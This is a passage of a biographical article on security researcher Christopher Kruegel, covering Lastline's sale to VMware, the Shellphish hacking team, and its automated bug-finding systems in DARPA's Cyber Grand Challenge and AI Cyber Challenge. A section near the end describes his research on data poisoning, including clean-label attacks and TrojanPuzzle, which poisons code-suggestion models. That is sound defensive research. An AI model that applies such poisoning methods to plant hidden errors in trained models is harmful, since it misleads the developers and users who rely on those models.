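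Kruegel returned as chief executive in May 2016 and served until September 2018, when John DiLullo, a former head of sales at F5 Networks, replaced him. Kruegel became chief product officer. In Lastline's announcement (2018), board member Barmak Meftah said the company needed someone who had already managed a worldwide operation.

### The sale and the years at VMware

VMware announced on 4 June 2020 that it would buy Lastline and completed the purchase on 18 June. The companies did not disclose the price. TechCrunch reported that VMware planned to lay off about 40 percent of Lastline's staff. ITPro put the number at roughly 50 people, but 40 percent of the 156 employees SiliconANGLE (2020) reported would be about 62. Both companies declined to comment on the report.

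VMware was best known for virtualisation, and Kruegel's 2014 paper had used its software as an example of a virtual machine that malware tries to detect. VMware wanted Lastline mainly for network security. VMware's networking software, NSX, already handled every packet on a customer's virtual network, so Lastline's analysis could run there without separate equipment to tap the traffic. Gillis also planned to pass Lastline's findings to Carbon Black, which VMware had bought the year before and whose software protects individual computers.

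In July 2020 Kruegel became vice president of security services in VMware's networking and security unit. Vigna joined the same unit as senior director of threat intelligence, according to VMware. Both were on leave from UCSB.

Broadcom, a maker of chips and business software, bought VMware in November 2023. According to Sophos' partner listing *VMware (formerly Lastline)*, Lastline's technology is now part of VMware NSX Network Detection and Response. The listing still describes a sandbox based on full-system emulation.

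No source found so far gives the date Kruegel left VMware. His curriculum vitae, which includes papers from August 2023, lists the VMware post without an end date, so he was probably still there in late 2022 or 2023. His current homepage mentions the sale of Lastline but no job at VMware.

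## SecLab, Shellphish and his present role, 2005–2026

Kruegel remained on the UCSB faculty throughout his years at Lastline and VMware. He became an associate professor in July 2009 and a full professor in July 2013, when he was also Lastline's chief scientist. His speaker biography for the 2014 Black Hat conference describes him as on leave, and his CV lists no courses between spring 2012 and winter 2016, or between spring 2020 and fall 2022.

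### SecLab and its doctoral students

At UCSB, Kruegel and Vigna run the Computer Security Lab, or SecLab. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Just the Hackers You Need* (2010) named Richard Kemmerer as a third leader, and UC Santa Barbara's *Success in DARPA Cyberdefense Competition Nets Team a Trip to the Finals* (2024) adds Wenbo Guo. SecLab describes its approach as offensive. Its members work out how an attacker could break a system, then build tools that find and fix such weaknesses automatically.

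Kruegel's research moved in the same direction. Anubis and Lastline's products analysed programs criminals had written, whereas much of his later work involves finding vulnerabilities, mistakes in legitimate programs that an attacker can exploit. His papers from 2022 and 2023 cover Windows drivers, Android apps, the built-in software of small devices, and contracts that run as programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

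Kruegel's curriculum vitae, from about 2023, lists 263 peer-reviewed publications, 94 of them at the four leading security conferences, and $37 million in research grants since 2005. It reports 47,466 citations and an h-index of 111, meaning that 111 of his papers had at least 111 citations each. Nearly all the papers have several authors, and many of the grants probably paid for other professors' work too, so the totals reflect the output of a large group.

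By then 26 students had finished doctorates with Kruegel as main adviser or co-adviser, six in Vienna and 20 at UCSB. Adam Doupé (2014) and Ruoyu "Fish" Wang (2018) became professors at Arizona State University, and Antonio Bianchi (2018) became a professor at Purdue University. All three stayed in Shellphish, the lab's hacking team, which now also draws students from their universities. In 2009 Kruegel started a summer programme, which he uses partly to recruit, that pays undergraduates, most of them from Europe, to spend three months on research with the lab's doctoral students.

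### The start of Shellphish

Shellphish began by playing capture-the-flag, a hacking contest, at DEF CON, a large annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. The organisers gave each team a server running programs with undisclosed flaws. Each team had to find the flaws, fix them on its own server, and exploit them on the other teams' servers to steal secret files called flags.

According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Bianchi, Borgolte and colleagues, 2017), Vigna founded the team in 2005 to enter this contest with his graduate students. The team won that July against seven others. UC Santa Barbara's announcement names Vigna as leader and lists Kruegel, by then back in Vienna, among the 12 members.

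A UCSB team had already come second in 2004. *A Dozen Years of Shellphish*, a 2015 set of slides by Yan Shoshitaishvili (Zardus), another of Kruegel's doctoral students, shows both Vigna and Kruegel at the team's beginnings in 2004. The founding date probably depends on whether the 2004 team counts as Shellphish. Either way, Kruegel was a very early member, but Bianchi and colleagues credit the founding to Vigna alone.

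Kruegel and Vigna now guide the team, which has grown to hundreds of people, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round* (2025).

### angr and the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016)

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, organised the Cyber Grand Challenge, a capture-the-flag contest without human players. Each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and repairs software flaws on its own. There were 104 entrants, according to UC Santa Barbara. SecLab was too busy to apply when DARPA offered to fund some teams from the outset, but a group of students built a prototype in a few weeks for the open qualifying round. The prototype crashed often, but it earned Shellphish one of the seven places in the final and $750,000 to build a better system.

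The team built on angr, an open-source tool from SecLab for analysing compiled programs. One of angr's main techniques is symbolic execution, which Kruegel, Robertson and Vigna had used on kernel modules in 2004. Suppose a program reads a four-byte number x and crashes only if 3x + 7 equals 1,000. angr treats x as an unknown and records the conditions the program places on it, instead of trying one value after another. When it reaches the crash, it solves those conditions and gets x = 331, an input that an analyst can feed to the real program.

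The usual alternative is a fuzzer, which runs a program on random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. A random guess at x has about a one in four billion chance of being 331. But a fuzzer can try inputs very quickly and easily passes looser checks, while symbolic execution slows down as the number of paths grows. The Shellphish prototype combined fuzzing with symbolic execution.

For the final, the team built Mechanical Phish, which also had to write working attacks and patches. Kevin Borgolte, a team member, told UC Santa Barbara that they started two months beforehand. The systems competed on 4 August 2016. Mechanical Phish came third, behind ForAllSecure's Mayhem and TECHx's Xandra (DARPA, 2016), and the team won another $750,000.

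Bianchi and colleagues report that Mechanical Phish carried out more successful attacks than any other system and that rivals broke into it on the fewest challenges. They attribute its lost points to poor game strategy. They were assessing their own system, though they also released its code.

Kruegel did not co-write that account, but seven of its 13 authors earned a master's degree or doctorate with him as main adviser or co-adviser. In 2017 he and Vigna wrote a paper with several of them, *Rise of the HaCRS*, on adding human assistance to cyber reasoning systems. DARPA later gave $2.2 million to a related project, which ran from 2019 to 2022.

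### ARTIPHISHELL and the AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025)

DARPA's second contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source software written in C and Java and gave teams access to large language models. Shellphish received $1 million in March 2024 to start work, according to ASU News' *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition* (2024). That August, it was one of seven teams out of 42 to reach the final, and DARPA awarded each finalist $2 million (DARPA, 2024). Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the finalists' code and the contest records in *SoK*.

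The team's system, ARTIPHISHELL, had more than 60 AI agents by UCSB's count, each using a language model for a particular job. Zhang and colleagues count 53 components, including conventional analysis tools. To see how these worked together, suppose an image library copies a picture's caption into a 256-byte space without checking the caption's length.

Static-analysis tools and language models first flag suspicious places in the code. Many of these warnings are false, so ARTIPHISHELL combines them in a weighted vote and starts with the places that score highest, here the line that copies the caption. To prove that the flaw is real, it must then produce an input that triggers it. One agent looks for an image file that makes the library reach the suspicious line, and a second alters the file until something goes wrong, for instance by giving it a 5,000-byte caption. Fuzzers work on the same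 code in parallel, and the agents and fuzzers exchange promising inputs. Language models also annotate the code to guide the fuzzer toward internal states worth exploring, a technique no other finalist used.

Once an input crashes the library, ARTIPHISHELL looks for the cause, which may be elsewhere in the code, such as in an earlier routine that reads the caption's length from the file. One component uses a language model to find the cause, while another takes a weighted vote based on crash records and static analysis. Two patch generators then propose repairs. One is an agent that can explore the code freely, and the other makes a single attempt using the results of program analysis.

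ARTIPHISHELL rebuilds the library with each proposed patch, then reruns the crashing files and the project's own tests, since a patch that rejected every caption would stop the crash but break the library. A language model judges whether the patch removes the cause or only hides the symptom. ARTIPHISHELL then fuzzes the patched library briefly to find variants of the crashing input that the patch doesn't stop. It keeps all the patches that pass, ranks them by how many crashing inputs they stop, and waits at least an hour before submitting the smallest set that stops them all. Waiting reduced the risk of penalties for duplicate patches, but it also lowered the score, because a submission lost up to half its value over time.

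In the final, the systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on 53 challenges. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. Shellphish came fifth of seven with 135.89 points, according to DARPA's award slides (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). Team Atlanta, led by researchers at Georgia Tech, won.

| | Shellphish | Team Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
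| Proving that a flaw exists | 47.94 | 79.71 |
| Patching it | 54.31 | 171.10 |
| Judging warnings from other tools | 8.47 | 5.99 |
| Linking results about the same flaw | 25.29 | 136.38 |
| Total, after penalties | 135.89 | 392.76 |
| Share of submissions that were correct | 94.83% | 91.27% |

Shellphish had the highest share of correct submissions, but it submitted too few good patches to compete for the top places. Each patch was worth three to six points, so its patching score corresponds to between 10 and 18 patches. Zhang and colleagues found that stability accounted for most of the differences between teams, since several systems partly or wholly stopped working during the six days. Shellphish reported several faults, including a wrongly set budget for language models. Its fifth place is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its techniques.

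The seven teams' combined results were much better than any one team's. Together they found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The often-quoted figure of 77 percent found comes from an earlier count of 70 planted flaws, which DARPA has since corrected.

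Another popular figure is $152, which the ACTION AI Institute gives as the average cost of finding and patching a flaw. On Carney's slides, it is the cost of one successful task, such as a patch or a single judgement on another tool's warning. The teams spent about $359,000 altogether, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched, although this includes the cost of several teams working on the same flaw.

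Anyone can get ARTIPHISHELL's code from the AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive*, and some of the team have started a company called Artiphishell. Wil Gibbs, an Arizona State doctoral student who co-led the contest team, is its chief executive. Arizona State University's *From hackademic to funded founder* names Lukas Dresel, whom Kruegel listed among his doctoral students in about 2023, as a co-founder, and Artiphishell's *Built by Hackers* names Jay Vadayath as another. The university's account does not mention Kruegel. The company has raised about $1.5 million for a product that checks warnings from other security tools. In one test, the product could reproduce only about 50 of 1,000 warnings as real flaws.

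### Research on AI's own weaknesses

Kruegel and his colleagues have also studied attacks on AI systems, particularly data poisoning. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from training data, which often comes from public sources that nobody checks closely. An attacker who adds a few specially made examples to this data can make the trained model produce errors the attacker has chosen. In a "clean-label" attack, the added examples are correctly labelled, so a person reviewing them may notice nothing odd.

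The dblp bibliography lists three papers on data poisoning by Kruegel, Vigna, Kruegel's doctoral student Hojjat Aghakhani and various co-authors. *Bullseye Polytope* (2021) presents a clean-label attack intended to work on models the attacker has not seen, and *Venomave* (2023) applies poisoning to speech recognition. *TrojanPuzzle* (2024) deals with models that suggest code to programmers. Poisoning is a particular worry for these models because they learn from large amounts of public code, and a programmer who accepts a bad suggestion may build a flaw into a new product.

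*Multi-Agent Taint Specification Extraction for Vulnerability Detection*, a 2026 paper that Kruegel co-wrote with Jonah Ghebremichael and others, uses AI to look for flaws in ordinary software. Taint analysis follows untrusted data through a program, much as Anubis followed a clock value into a file name. An analysis tool first needs a specification of where untrusted data enters and where it could do harm. Writing these specifications by hand is slow, so in the paper a group of AI agents produces them.

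When the team submitted ARTIPHISHELL in June 2025, Kruegel said he believed the system had "meaningfully advanced the state-of-the-art in software security". He added that he hoped to win, but saw the students' experiences and the bonds they formed as the true reward. In the same announcement, Vigna said that AI had greatly changed how the team attacked difficult problems.

### Present posts and honours

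Alongside his professorship, Kruegel leads UCSB's Cyber Security Center with Vigna, although Vigna's UCSB faculty profile lists only Vigna as director. Vigna also directs ACTION, a $20 million research institute based at UCSB and funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) to develop AI agents for computer security. AI Institutes lists Kruegel under "Institute Leadership" and connects him with ACTION's work on agents that assess systems, detect attacks and trace who carried them out.

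Besides the TR35 and the Test of Time Award, Kruegel received an NSF CAREER award in 2009, with a five-year grant of $405,000 for research on malicious code, and an IBM Faculty Award in 2011. In 2018 the National Security Agency gave its prize for the best scientific cybersecurity paper to *How Shall We Play a Game*, a game-theory model of cyber-warfare that he wrote with Tiffany Bao, Shoshitaishvili, Wang, Vigna and David Brumley. The IEEE Computer Society's security and privacy committee gave him its Distinguished Service Award in 2019, after he had helped chair the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy two years running. UCSB's Academic Senate has also honoured him as an outstanding graduate mentor, according to his university profile.

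The Association for Computing Machinery has since named him a Fellow in its 2023 class (ACM, 2024), and the IEEE has elected him a Fellow in its class of 2025 "for contributions to security, malware detection and vulnerability analysis" (IEEE Computer Society, 2024).
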